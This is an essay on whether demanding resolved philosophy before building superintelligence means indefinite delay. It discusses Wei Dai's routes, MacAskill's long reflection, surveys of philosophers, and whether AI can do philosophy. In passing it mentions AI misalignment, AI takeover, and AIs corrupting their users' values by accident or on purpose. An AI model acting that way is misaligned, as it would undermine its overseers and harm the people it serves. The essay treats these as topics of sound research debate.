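# The objection that requiring solved philosophy before advanced AI means indefinite delay

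## The demand for solved philosophy and the objection to it

How people should use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on philosophical questions, such as what is valuable, which beings have interests that count, and how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers have worked on these questions for more than two thousand years and still disagree. Some people in debates about AI safety have therefore suggested that humanity should answer them before it builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The strict form of this suggestion, the resolution standard, is that nobody may build superintelligence until humanity has resolved the philosophical questions that bear on it.

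The objection to the standard is that questions of this kind never get resolved, so a rule that makes building advanced AI wait for answers would in effect ban it indefinitely. Such a ban could do great harm. People would die whom better medicine might have saved, and civilisation would be less able to deal with dangers unrelated to AI. How much the objection matters depends on whether anyone holds the strict standard, and on whether the objection also applies to the milder requirements that people do hold.

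### Why a powerful system needs philosophical answers

Unlike a chess program, a system that manages a large part of an economy or plans for a government needs something that functions as a view about the good life, because choosing between plans means ranking their outcomes. If a government asks such a system to reduce suffering as far as a budget allows, the system has to either count the suffering of farmed fish or leave it out, and both options take a position on whether that suffering matters. The same applies to software that might be conscious, and to people who will exist only if a certain policy is adopted. The system will also have to choose between a tiny chance of an enormous benefit and a near-certain modest one. Even if the builders never discussed these questions, their system will act on some answer to them, which came from its training or its instructions.

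People act on unexamined answers to philosophical questions all the time, and the damage is mostly reversible because people with bad views lose arguments and elections, and eventually die. Writers on AI worry about lock-in, a state in which particular values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct them. Superintelligence could plausibly cause lock-in, since software does not age and whoever directs the most capable system might be able to stop everyone else from changing its instructions.

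*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues from history that the values of the day very likely contain a serious mistake. His example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still thought slavery was justified, because he believed some people could not have good lives without it. A society with the power to make Aristotle's best judgement permanent would have kept slavery forever.

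An outcome like that can count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a civilisation stuck for good with a terrible moral error fits the second part. The computer engineer Wei Dai opens *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) by claiming that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas "would likely cause astronomical (or beyond astronomical) waste". The phrase recalls a 2003 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value humanity loses through delay. Advocates of both caution and speed can therefore appeal to the size of the future.

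The philosophical worry applies even to a perfectly obedient system, because it would carry out its makers' mistakes with great efficiency. The worry is therefore distinct from the usual fear about superintelligence, which is misalignment, where the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

### Wei Dai's argument and its five routes

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He assumes for the sake of argument that everything else about the AI goes well, then lists the ways he knows of that the philosophy could go well too.

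The most direct way is for humans to solve the important philosophical problems themselves before the AI exists, then build their answers into it. This plan would put the resolution standard into practice.

Another approach is to solve metaphilosophy, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Meta-Philosophy* entry defines as "the philosophy of philosophy itself", or the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right. Wei Dai aims to understand philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning. This is a demanding standard, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing beforehand whether the theorem is true, and nobody has a comparable procedure for an argument about consciousness or personal identity. With such a procedure, builders could leave the individual questions open and let the AI work through them.

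Builders might also do without the theory. An AI could learn to reason philosophically from human examples, even if people cannot explain how they do it, or it could consult simulations of human thinkers.

Wei Dai at first saw only those ways. Other people later suggested two more, which he says made him slightly more optimistic. In one, humanity coordinates to stop technological progress after it has AI but before it colonises space, then spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. The other relies on corrigible AIs, which accept correction from their users and keep deferring to them. Some of those users will care about getting philosophy right. Their AIs would protect them and secure a fair share of the universe's resources for them until they have found the answers, and if there are enough such users, the future would turn out mostly good.

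He concludes that it seems hard to follow any route on the list without something going wrong. Competition will push developers to hurry, and coordination is hard. People also have what he calls "human safety problems," meaning that their values may break down when they suddenly gain new powers or when someone manipulates them very skillfully.

That claim is about how small the target is, and it doesn't directly imply a rule about when to build. Only one of the five routes requires solving everything first. The other four allow humanity to build the AI while most philosophical questions are still open, but each requires something else: a theory of good reasoning, a faithful way of copying human reasoning, an agreement to halt, or users whose values survive using the AI.

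Commenters on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* raised several objections to its list. One of them, Shmi, called it an argument from lack of imagination. Wei Dai replied that he had claimed only to list the routes people had thought of, and that when people work on a problem for some time and find every plausible approach difficult, this is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi granted the point but gave an example from physics. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, became the most precise theory in physics while remaining, in Shmi's words, "mathematically inconsistent to this day". Perhaps AI developers could likewise make adequate progress with deep problems unsolved.

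William_S, another commenter, suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, even if solving them fully, to get the best possible future, is very hard or impossible. Wei Dai accepted that there is "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but thought it unwise to count on this when the aim is to minimise existential risk. He guessed that humanity would fairly likely need at least a hundred years.

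Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He argued that if its overseers care about philosophy and avoid unnecessary risks, they can work on metaphilosophy together with the AI, which should be easier than working on it now. Wei Dai was not persuaded, because he expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy and saw no plausible way to stop AIs from corrupting their users' values in the meantime, by accident or because someone wanted them to. They disagree about the order of the work, but neither asks for every philosophical question to be solved before anyone builds advanced AI.

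### Who holds which standard

It is hard to find anyone who defends the strict standard as a policy. The closest position in the field's history concerned only one branch of philosophy, decision theory (the theory of how a rational agent should choose). In the early discussions around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the study of AI alignment, some people thought decision theory should be fully solved before anyone built advanced AI. They worried about particular failures, such as an AI that gives in to threats it should have ignored.

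Wei Dai's own position is weaker than the strict standard but still demanding. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai considers a first pause in AI development that ends only once people know how to build aligned AIs that are "philosophically and strategically competent". Philosophical competence is the ability to reach correct conclusions on philosophical questions. This requirement specifies what would end the delay. Because it concerns an ability, people could meet it without knowing beforehand what the AIs would conclude about ethics.

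He picked that ability because developers train AI systems on very large amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. No test can show within seconds that a theory of consciousness is right, for example. He has therefore warned for several years that AI could be differentially bad at philosophy, meaning worse at it than at other intellectual work. If nobody addresses this gap, it might widen just as the philosophical stakes rise.

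Wei Dai comes closer to the strict version elsewhere, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. He writes that without a long pause, such as one of several decades, humanity will probably fail to reduce at least one of several risks other than AI takeover to an acceptable level. Treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, which he calls a notoriously hard philosophical problem. That would require an answer, or something near one, to a particular question that philosophers have failed to settle. Defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which he thinks may take "at least multiple decades", judging by neighbouring fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. He also lists the concentration of power, which may have no good solution. He would prefer to use a pause to raise human intelligence,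 so he does not expect today's philosophers to do all this by themselves.

MacAskill's proposal lets people build advanced AI before the philosophy is solved, but restricts what they do with it. The long reflection, a term that he popularised and that the economist Robin Hanson, among others, has criticised, is a proposed period after humanity has secured its survival, in which it works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which MichaelA quotes, suggests a period of tens of thousands of years and gives spreading to the stars as an example of an irreversible step. MacAskill describes the people doing the reflecting as already having far more technological power than we do now, with AI systems supplying arguments and humans keeping the final judgement. He would think it reckless to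 tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He also allows that some disagreements may never go away, in which case humanity should compromise and let different parts of civilisation follow different values.

Most people in the field seem to ask for less than either man. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai complains that almost nobody else works on metaphilosophy and describes four unnamed acquaintances. The first expects the leading AI project to get far enough ahead to copy human minds into software and leave the philosophical questions to the copies. The second believes that making AIs philosophically competent will not be very hard and has an unpublished idea for doing it. The other two take the problem seriously but work on something else. As he describes them, none of the four wants AI development to wait for philosophy.

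Almost nobody holds the strict standard that the objection attacks, but the objection may still apply to Wei Dai's weaker requirement. In the 2019 comments, he remarks that solving metaphilosophy "is itself a philosophical problem". If philosophical problems in general are never resolved, this one probably won't be either, so an objector can make the same argument about metaphilosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, asks whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. It also raises the possibility that a good future depends more on well-designed institutions than on agreement among philosophers. A blogger, chelsea (2026), complained that the conversation seems to assume moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks. If they have none, it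 is unclear what would count as a solution.

### The objection in five steps

Written out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. The resolution standard forbids building superintelligence until humanity has resolved the philosophical questions that bear on it.
2. Humanity will never resolve those questions, or will never be able to recognise that it has.
3. So in practice the standard forbids building superintelligence for ever.
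4. Never building it is worse than building it with the questions open.
5. So people should reject the standard.

Step 1 only restates the standard. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which combines the claim that a question has no answer with the separate claim that it has an answer nobody can certify. Either claim is enough for step 3, because a builder who must wait for a certified answer waits just as long in both cases.

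People often treat "nobody knows when this will end" as if it meant "this will never end", and step 3 depends on the second claim. An indefinite delay has no set end date, while a permanent ban is meant never to end. If a court orders a factory to close until its water is clean, the delay is indefinite, but the factory may reopen next month. The order is permanent in effect only if nothing the owners do could ever clean the water. A proposal to wait until AIs are philosophically competent also sets a condition without a date, so the objector has to show that the condition can't be met, not just that nobody knows when it will be.

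Step 4 is the value judgement that *N* < *B*, where *N* is the value of a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence and *B* is the value of building it soon with the questions still open. A supporter of a limited pause can agree, because they only have to believe that *W(T)* > *B* for some finite *T*, where *W(T)* is the value of building it after waiting *T* years. If a century of work made a terrible mistake much less likely, *W*(100) could be larger than *B* even though *B* is larger than *N*. The argument therefore works against standards that would delay superintelligence forever. To work against a long but finite delay, it needs another premise about the harms and benefits of waiting.

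The size of the gap between *N* and *B*, and even which of the two is larger, depends on whose lives are counted. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or will exist anyway, matters. A ban then harms the sick and the ageing, as well as later generations who will be born in any case and could have lived better. The enormous populations that superintelligence might make possible are not harmed if they never exist. On an impersonal view their lives count too, so giving up superintelligence for ever could be a greater loss than any in human history.

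The views also differ on how much the length of a delay matters. A fifty-year delay looks terrible to a person-affecting thinker who expects AI to cure the diseases of ageing, because most adults alive today would die before it ended. It may hardly matter to an impersonal thinker. MacAskill, who has billions of years in view, calls even a million-year delay "actually just very little time indeed". For such a thinker, whether the delay is indefinite or permanent is almost all that matters, while the person-affecting thinker may find the two about equally bad.

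Philosophers dispute which of these views is correct, so anyone who asserts step 4 with confidence has already taken a side on one of the questions that the standard requires to be resolved first. The objector can reply that a government that bans superintelligence also acts on a contestable ranking of outcomes before the philosophy is finished. If nobody may take a momentous step while the questions are open, it is hard to see why forgoing a technology for centuries should be exempt. Both sides must then compare risks under uncertainty, and advocates of caution can still argue that forgoing a technology is easier to reverse than releasing it.

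Step 5 rules out only one condition for ending a delay, the resolution standard. Someone can accept all five steps and still want a pause until engineers can show that their systems are under control, or until governments have agreed on inspections.

### Impossible, uncheckable, or a pretext

A commenter on Wei Dai's shortform page stated the objection directly. The commenter feared that people who work on metaphilosophy without narrowing its scope would use the lack of any solution "to justify very costly policies like AI pauses", without having shown why the problem matters so much. The commenter agreed that some people should work on metaphilosophy, but thought the goal as Wei Dai frames it was either impossible or, in most cases, out of reach until superintelligence exists. The commenter also guessed that using philosophy and politics to capture perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's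 value would be far easier than capturing all of it.

That complaint combines charges that call for different evidence. One is that the standard is impossible to meet. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubts that "metaphilosophy" refers to anything coherent, and suggests that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Wei Dai conceded in reply that this was "definitely a possibility". If so, waiting would never produce the missing answer. Another participant argued that if there is no correct method to discover, people have to choose which ways of reasoning they endorse, and they had better do it before they hand decisions to agents smarter than themselves, because an AI cannot look up a fact that does not exist. On this reading, impossibility removes the need to wait for a discovery but gives people a reason to wait until they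 have made a decision, which they can do by a deadline.

Even if philosophy were solved, people might be unable to verify it. If a philosopher published the correct theory of value next year, many of her colleagues would reject it, as they have rejected every other theory, and a regulator deciding whether the standard had been met would see one more disputed book. Wei Dai's weaker requirement faces the same difficulty. To certify an AI as philosophically competent, examiners need some way to tell good philosophical arguments from merely persuasive ones, and that is much of what a solution to metaphilosophy was supposed to provide. The regulator would need a test or procedure that people with different philosophical views accept beforehand, which a proof that the questions have answers would not provide.

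The charge of pretext is that people who propose the standard want no superintelligence on any terms, and have chosen a condition they expect nobody to meet because "wait until we are wise enough" sounds more reasonable than "never". Even if this is true of some of them, it doesn't affect the merits of the standard, since people can support a good rule for bad reasons. The charge also describes the debate poorly. The same commenter who doubted that metaphilosophy has a subject matter wanted more time before superintelligence arrives, to allow for government regulation and practical safety work, so people who want delay don't need an unsolvable problem as an excuse. Wei Dai has also named a condition on which the first pause would end. The charge would have more force against someone who asks for resolved philosophy but, when pressed, cannot describe any finding, test or agreement that would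 be enough.

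## Whether philosophical questions can ever count as settled

Step 2 of the objection holds that humanity will never resolve the philosophical questions that bear on superintelligence, or will never be able to recognise that it has. Whether that is true depends on what "resolved" or "settled" means. People in this debate use the words for at least four different things:

- *Agreement*: nearly all experts accept the same answer.
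- *Truth*: somebody has found the correct answer, whether or not other people accept it.
- *Method*: people know a reliable procedure for reaching correct answers, even if they have not yet applied it to the question.
- *Sufficiency*: people know enough to make the decision in front of them, even if the question stays open.

A question can be settled in one of these senses and open in another. For example, European astronomers in 1400 agreed that the sun went round the earth, but they were wrong. A child who has learned long division has a method for answering division problems she has not yet solved. A doctor who cannot tell which of two infections a patient has may still know enough to prescribe a drug that treats both.

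### What surveys of philosophers show

The best evidence on agreement comes from two surveys by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2009 they sent 30 questions to members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, and 931 people answered, a little under half of those invited. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the broader 2020 survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23 per cent) completed. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten from a further list of 60. Respondents marked the answers they accepted or leaned towards, or gave another reply, such as that the question was too unclear to answer.

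In 2020, 62 per cent of the philosophers surveyed favoured moral realism and 26 per cent were against it. On physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, 52 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Among the three main families of ethical theory, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32 per cent favoured deontology, which starts from duties; and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Some endorsed more than one.

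Newcomb's problem is a standard test case in decision theory. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that holds a small sum. A highly accurate forecaster has already put a fortune in the closed box, but only if she expected the player to take that box alone. About 39 per cent of respondents favoured taking both boxes, 31 per cent favoured taking one, and the rest gave another answer.

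To compare the two rounds, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at departments like those they had surveyed in 2009, and counted only people who chose a single answer.

| Question and answer | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Non-physicalism | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 |
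| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Newcomb's problem: one box | 21.3 | 20.1 |

None of these figures moved by as much as four points in eleven years. Among people who answered both times, most positions gained or lost less than two points relative to their rivals, which Bourget and Chalmers take as some confirmation that philosophers seldom change their minds. This evidence is imperfect because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, but the totals would shift if philosophers were converging on an answer.

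A regulator who waited for expert agreement would also have to decide who the experts are. In 2020, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to choose that field. The survey data are consistent with both explanations.

### Why philosophers converge so little

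Eleven years may be too short a period to judge by. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) compares philosophy with mathematics and the natural sciences over a longer period. David Hilbert listed 23 open problems in mathematics in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and have come close on almost none. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) likewise reports no convergence on the big questions, despite long-term growth in professional philosophers' output.

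Chalmers's explanation is that a philosopher can nearly always deny a premise of an opponent's argument without giving up much. A chemist who rejects a well-replicated measurement loses her colleagues' respect, while a philosopher who rejects a plausible claim about consciousness usually just ends up with a slightly more complicated theory. Both sides leave the argument with better versions of their original positions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Daily Nous quotes in *Progress & New Ideas in Philosophy*, agrees that his discipline has "no undisputed foundational premises". Chalmers also considers deeper causes. Philosophical questions may be further from any data, some disputes may be merely verbal, and philosophers tend to hand a question over to a new science once somebody finds a way to answer it. He thinks each of these probably contributes, but that together they don't fully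 explain the difference between philosophy and the sciences.

He does think philosophers are good at refuting things. His example is the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which most philosophers think Edmund Gettier disproved by describing people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck. Even this example is weaker than it looks, because 24 per cent of those who answered the question in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards this definition. Some of them may have had a repaired version in mind, although they could have chosen "other analysis" instead.

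Other philosophers see more progress. Daniel Stoljar (2017), in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that the historical record favours optimism once people are clear about what philosophical problems are. His main example, as described in *Thinking about Progress* by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, is Descartes's problem about mind and body. Stoljar claims that this problem is solved, and that people overlook this because philosophers now discuss a different problem under the same name. Bryan Frances adds that philosophers stop discussing what they agree on, so an observer hears mostly disputes. In the 2020 survey, 42 per cent of philosophers said that there is a lot of progress in their subject, and 47 per cent said a little. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, replies to Stoljar that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth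 century.

Even if Stoljar is right, his kind of progress does little to help anyone meet the resolution standard. People who build a superintelligence need answers to the questions that are open when they build it, and solving Descartes's problem doesn't help them if the problem that replaces it matters just as much. If each solved problem leads to a new one, there will always be unsolved problems.

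### Being right without being able to show it

Herman Cappelen, another optimist whom Dellsén and colleagues discuss, denies that progress requires agreement. He compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a golden coin, where the group has found the coin once one of them has. In this sense, individual philosophers may already have answered many philosophical questions. More than a thousand of the philosophers who took the 2020 survey favored moral realism and several hundred others opposed it, so many of them are right whether or not it is true.

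The comparison works for coins because everyone can see that the finder is holding gold. Chalmers accepts that a person with a good argument may know its conclusion even when equally able colleagues reject it. But he doubts that a community can collectively know the answer when its experts seriously disagree, and a government acting for that community has no way to tell which expert is right.

Some philosophers, including Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen, think humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Van Inwagen reasons that it would be a strange coincidence if human ability were just at the level required. Chalmers replies that such coincidences do happen, since humans seem to be only just capable of a vast range of science and mathematics, and he regards the matter as open. It is therefore much harder to argue that nobody will ever find the answers than that nobody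 will be able to confirm them.

Whether a philosophical question is settled matters to people who want to build on the answer, as an old exchange on LessWrong shows. Yudkowsky had said that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Wei Dai found the solution unsatisfactory. He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that Yudkowsky would take on philosophical problems and "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". Failing to solve them didn't worry him, because it would only waste donors' money. He noted that the people who first proposed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had missed problems that others later found in those ideas.

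Another participant answered that it depends on the threshold for "solved". He thought that people had resolved major issues about free will and the nature of truth and that only subtle ones remained, although many philosophers still argued for the wrong side of the resolved issues. Someone else replied that the threshold should be high because the underlying question was whether an AI design was safe. They can both be right, since a partial solution may be a real achievement and still be bad to build into a system that nobody can correct afterwards.

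### A method, and the tree of arguments

A reliable method is a less demanding goal than a complete set of answers, because people could apply one method to many questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Wei Dai asks for roughly this when he makes philosophical competence the condition for ending a pause.

Philosophers' present methods do not look reliable. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* describes how some theorists argue that the best explanation of so little convergence is that some philosophers, perhaps most or all, are unreliable, and that since nobody can tell which ones, nobody's philosophical judgement is justified. Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey provides more direct evidence. It included two cases about killing one person to save five, one by turning a railway switch and the other by pushing someone off a footbridge. Among those who would not push,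 84 per cent would turn the switch if they met the switch case first, but only 67 per cent if they met it second. The order of the questions should not affect which answer is right. However, Bourget and Chalmers found hardly any effects that strong between other pairs of questions, so this pair should not be taken as typical.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai gives a structural reason why the difficulty might persist. He pictures the work on a philosophical problem as an exponentially large tree of arguments, counterarguments, replies to the counterarguments and so on. If every argument has three replies, for instance, the tenth round of replies contains 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, arguments. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore to solve the problem, so they rely on intuition to choose which branches to follow. Philosophers who have read the same literature,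 and so have seen the same part of the tree, still reach very different conclusions.

Size alone does not make a problem hopeless, since mathematicians regularly find proofs among an exponentially large number of possible steps. Once someone has found a proof, others can check it without exploring the rest of the tree. Philosophers have to consider the other branches too, because an objection on an unexplored one might overturn their conclusion. A philosopher in the same discussion, who had moved into AI safety work, said that checking a philosophical argument takes almost as long as producing it. He hoped that AI systems could map the tree, while Wei Dai feared that they would add more branches than people could read.

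The disagreement between readers is the more serious problem. If two people have seen the same arguments and still differ, more arguments may not help. The same philosopher gave the example of Derek Parfit, who spent decades on a book meant to settle the central questions of ethics and persuaded few of his colleagues. Parfit thought some reasons for acting apply regardless of what a person wants, but the philosopher Bernard Williams said he did not have the concept of such a reason.

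Anyone who claims to have a reliable method for answering philosophical questions could test it on cases where people now agree about the answer. For example, they could check whether it would have led people to condemn slavery using only the arguments available in Aristotle's time. Failure would count against the method, but success would be weaker evidence for it, since its designers know which answer they want. The objector can fairly say that nobody has such a method or a full test for one, but this doesn't show that people could never have them.

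### Enough for the decision at hand

People rarely need the correct theory to make a good decision. Suppose a precaution has a downside of size *c* and prevents a harm of size *h* if some philosophical claim is true. Someone who gives the claim a probability of *p*, and weighs outcomes by their probability, should take the precaution when *p* × *h* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*h*. If the harm is a hundred times as large as the downside, the threshold is 1 per cent, so a person who thinks the claim 5 per cent likely and a person who thinks it 90 per cent likely should both take the precaution. The question is settled enough for the decision when all reasonable probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold.

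The surveys show that people can agree about what to do without agreeing on why. Philosophers who split three ways over ethical theory agreed by 82 per cent to 13 that abortion in the first trimester is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and by 75 per cent to 18 that capital punishment is not. But they were almost evenly divided on eating animals, with 48 per cent considering meat permissible and 45 per cent favouring vegetarianism or veganism.

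Some philosophical questions have no answer without drawbacks, so waiting for one is pointless. In population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some implication that most people find hard to accept. People will have to choose which implication to accept, and the proof does not determine that choice.

Sufficiency is also easier to verify than agreement or truth. People with rival theories can each work out what their own theory recommends and see whether the recommendations match. But they need to weigh risks in roughly the same way, and philosophers dispute whether multiplying a harm's probability by its size makes sense when the probability is tiny and the harm is enormous.

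The larger difficulty is deciding how much belongs to "the decision at hand". If people can correct a superintelligence after they have built it, they need to settle only a few questions before launch, mainly about how to keep it correctable and what it must not do in the meantime. They can leave other questions, such as the ethics of settling other galaxies, for later. If the launch causes lock-in, however, it fixes the answers to all these questions at once, and "enough for the decision" becomes nearly as demanding as the resolution standard. The objection's success against a requirement of sufficiency therefore depends partly on whether engineers can build a superintelligence that people can correct after launch.

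### How long people think it would take

The most quoted figures for the length of a long reflection are so large that objectors can use them to argue that the delay would be effectively permanent. The Global Priorities Institute suggested tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill was untroubled by a million. On LessWrong, the user RobertM asked what people could possibly mean by such numbers. He would be somewhat surprised if it took even a hundred years to devise a working form of "indirect normativity", in which builders give an AI a procedure for working out what to value instead of a list of values. A thousand years seemed "crazy" to him, and he took a million as a sign that somebody was "doing something very dumb".

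Another user replied that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord meant it would be worth taking thousands of years if humanity needed that long to be nearly sure of the right answer before locking anything in, not that they expected it to take that long. RobertM accepted the correction and said that this made more sense than expecting such a long delay. MacAskill's figure of a million years likewise describes how long he would be willing to wait, so it is weak evidence about how long the philosophy would take.

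The actual forecasts are shorter, and they concern different tasks. RobertM's figure of under a century is for finding a procedure, which is a much smaller task than finding the answers it would give. Wei Dai guessed at least several decades for metaphilosophy and a hundred years or more for solving the important problems well. The user who corrected RobertM mentioned unpublished discussions in which people seriously considered a reflection lasting only weeks, with many fast AI systems doing most of the thinking. None of these estimates rests on a worked-out model, and a range from weeks to more than a century mostly shows that nobody knows. Not everyone in the exchange accepted that the task has an end. One participant thought reflection would probably not lead to a single set of values, because the result would depend on the route people took.

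### The example of digital minds

A government might have to decide how people may treat software that could be conscious. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers asked about 1,100 philosophers which groups have at least some conscious members. For AI systems of the time, 82 per cent rejected consciousness and 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it, a much closer agreement than on moral realism or physicalism. For future AI systems, 39 per cent accepted it, 27 per cent rejected it, and the rest took neither side. The agreement about "current" systems concerned the software of 2020, so applying it to the far more capable systems of 2026 requires a further argument. Even full agreement on consciousness would leave open what people owe to a conscious program that can be copied a million times.

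Someone may already have published the right theory of digital minds. A third of the philosophers who answered a separate question favoured functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, so the right software could have one. Even if they are right, several rival theories have supporters who are just as confident.

A reliable method would be a test for consciousness. Researchers could check it on adult humans, whom 95 per cent of survey respondents counted as conscious, and on cats, at 89 per cent. Support falls to 65 per cent for fish and 35 per cent for flies, so researchers would run out of agreed cases well before they reached a machine. A test that gave the right results for every mammal might be detecting a feature of brains that software wouldn't need in order to be conscious.

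Whether a question is sufficiently settled depends on the decision. If a company can keep copies of its retired models for a small fee, and deleting them would be a serious wrong if they matter morally, then *c*/*h* is low, and even a sceptic who puts the chance at 2 per cent might agree to pay. The government can settle that this year. It doesn't know enough to decide whether to create billions of digital people and give them the vote. Refusing them rights if they are conscious could be among the worst injustices in history, but if they aren't, humanity would be handing its future to things that experience nothing. Because both errors would be so serious, the threshold falls somewhere in the middle of the range, where informed people disagree. The government can postpone this decision while it deals with the inexpensive precautions.

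Step 2 therefore holds up well against anyone who asks for agreement or certainty before superintelligence, because philosophers are far from both on the questions that matter most and have no accepted way to certify an answer. It is plausible but unproven against those who ask for a reliable method. It is weakest against those who ask only that people know enough to take the next step. People can often know that much while the theories remain in dispute, provided that the step does not commit them to all the later ones.

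## Whether waiting would produce the missing answers

A delay is justified only if something improves during it. In the notation used earlier, *W(T)*, the value of building superintelligence after *T* years, has to rise for at least part of the wait. If philosophers in 2075 are no closer to a reliable method than today, fifty years of waiting will have achieved nothing in philosophy, though engineers might have used the time to make the systems safer. People who favour waiting expect philosophical progress from more human work on metaphilosophy, from raising human intelligence, or from AI itself.

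### What people could do without AI

Wei Dai's career offers some evidence about the pace of human work on metaphilosophy. He took up the subject at about 35, and some ten years later he wrote in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he was not making much progress on it by himself. But this is only one person's experience, and since he thinks almost nobody else has tried, a few hundred full-time researchers might do much better.

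Wei Dai is alarmed that so few researchers work on metaphilosophy. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the alignment teams at AI companies have virtually no professional philosophical oversight, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. A philosopher who had moved into AI safety replied that at least a few philosophers work on alignment at Anthropic, and that academic philosophers already study many of the questions on Wei Dai's list, including what counts as correct philosophical reasoning. He said that understanding any one of these questions requires thinking hard about at least ten papers and probably writing a book, and that people usually end up with a best guess. If the philosopher is right, metaphilosophy is less neglected than Wei Dai believes, and new recruits are less likely to make quick gains.

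An even more pessimistic essay on the same forum concerns what its author calls post-alignment problems, which would remain even if AI systems did what their makers intended. Examples include the welfare of AIs, the misuse of AI by malevolent people, and moral error. The author says some similar philosophical problems have seen "depressingly little progress in 300 years" and expects no meaningful progress on these in the next ten years. Getting even one of the several problems wrong could be catastrophic, but most research addresses only one. If there were six such problems and researchers had an independent, even chance of solving each in time, the probability of solving all six would be 1 in 64.

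The author still concludes that a pause is the best available option, but has serious doubts about whether it is achievable or would help. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they mostly ignore the other problems, so nobody is likely to solve those on the current course. However, most humans don't care much about AI welfare or wild animal suffering either, so a pause wouldn't ensure that people use the time to work on such philosophical questions. An aligned superintelligence might also handle them better than humans would.

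Wei Dai thinks that the vast majority of humans lack both the raw cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that a pause should therefore be combined with raising human intelligence. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, similarly suggest that a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" could eventually help the world through the transition.

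A plan that relies on altered embryos would require a pause of a generation or more, because a child born in the first year of the pause would need at least twenty years to become a researcher. A treatment that worked on adults would be quicker, if anyone could develop one.

It is also unclear how much greater intelligence would help. If Peter van Inwagen is right that humans are not intelligent enough for the big questions, more intelligent humans might answer some of them. But Aristotle defended slavery despite his intelligence, and Parfit and Williams did not come to agree about reasons for acting despite theirs. More intelligent philosophers would spot bad arguments faster, but where a dispute comes down to different starting intuitions, they might only defend both sides better.

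### Handing the work to AI

*Can AI do philosophy?* is the fullest case that AI could supply the answers. Matthew Adelstein wrote it under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate very fast AI progress. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to work out the truth about the most important moral questions, but he doesn't estimate when. He also thinks AIs that miss the right answers would probably still come closer to them than humans do.

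One of his reasons is that philosophy needs no experiments, so AIs could think about a question like Newcomb's problem as fast as their hardware allows. Another is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them philosophical ability as a by-product. If humans came to know philosophical truths that way, AIs whose makers aim at philosophical competence should be able to learn more. The analogy assumes that humans have such knowledge. His examples include the falsehood of logical positivism, a school that dismissed most traditional philosophy as meaningless. But this is an example of refuting a theory, which David Chalmers thinks philosophers already do well. It is weaker evidence that humans or AIs can establish which theory is true.

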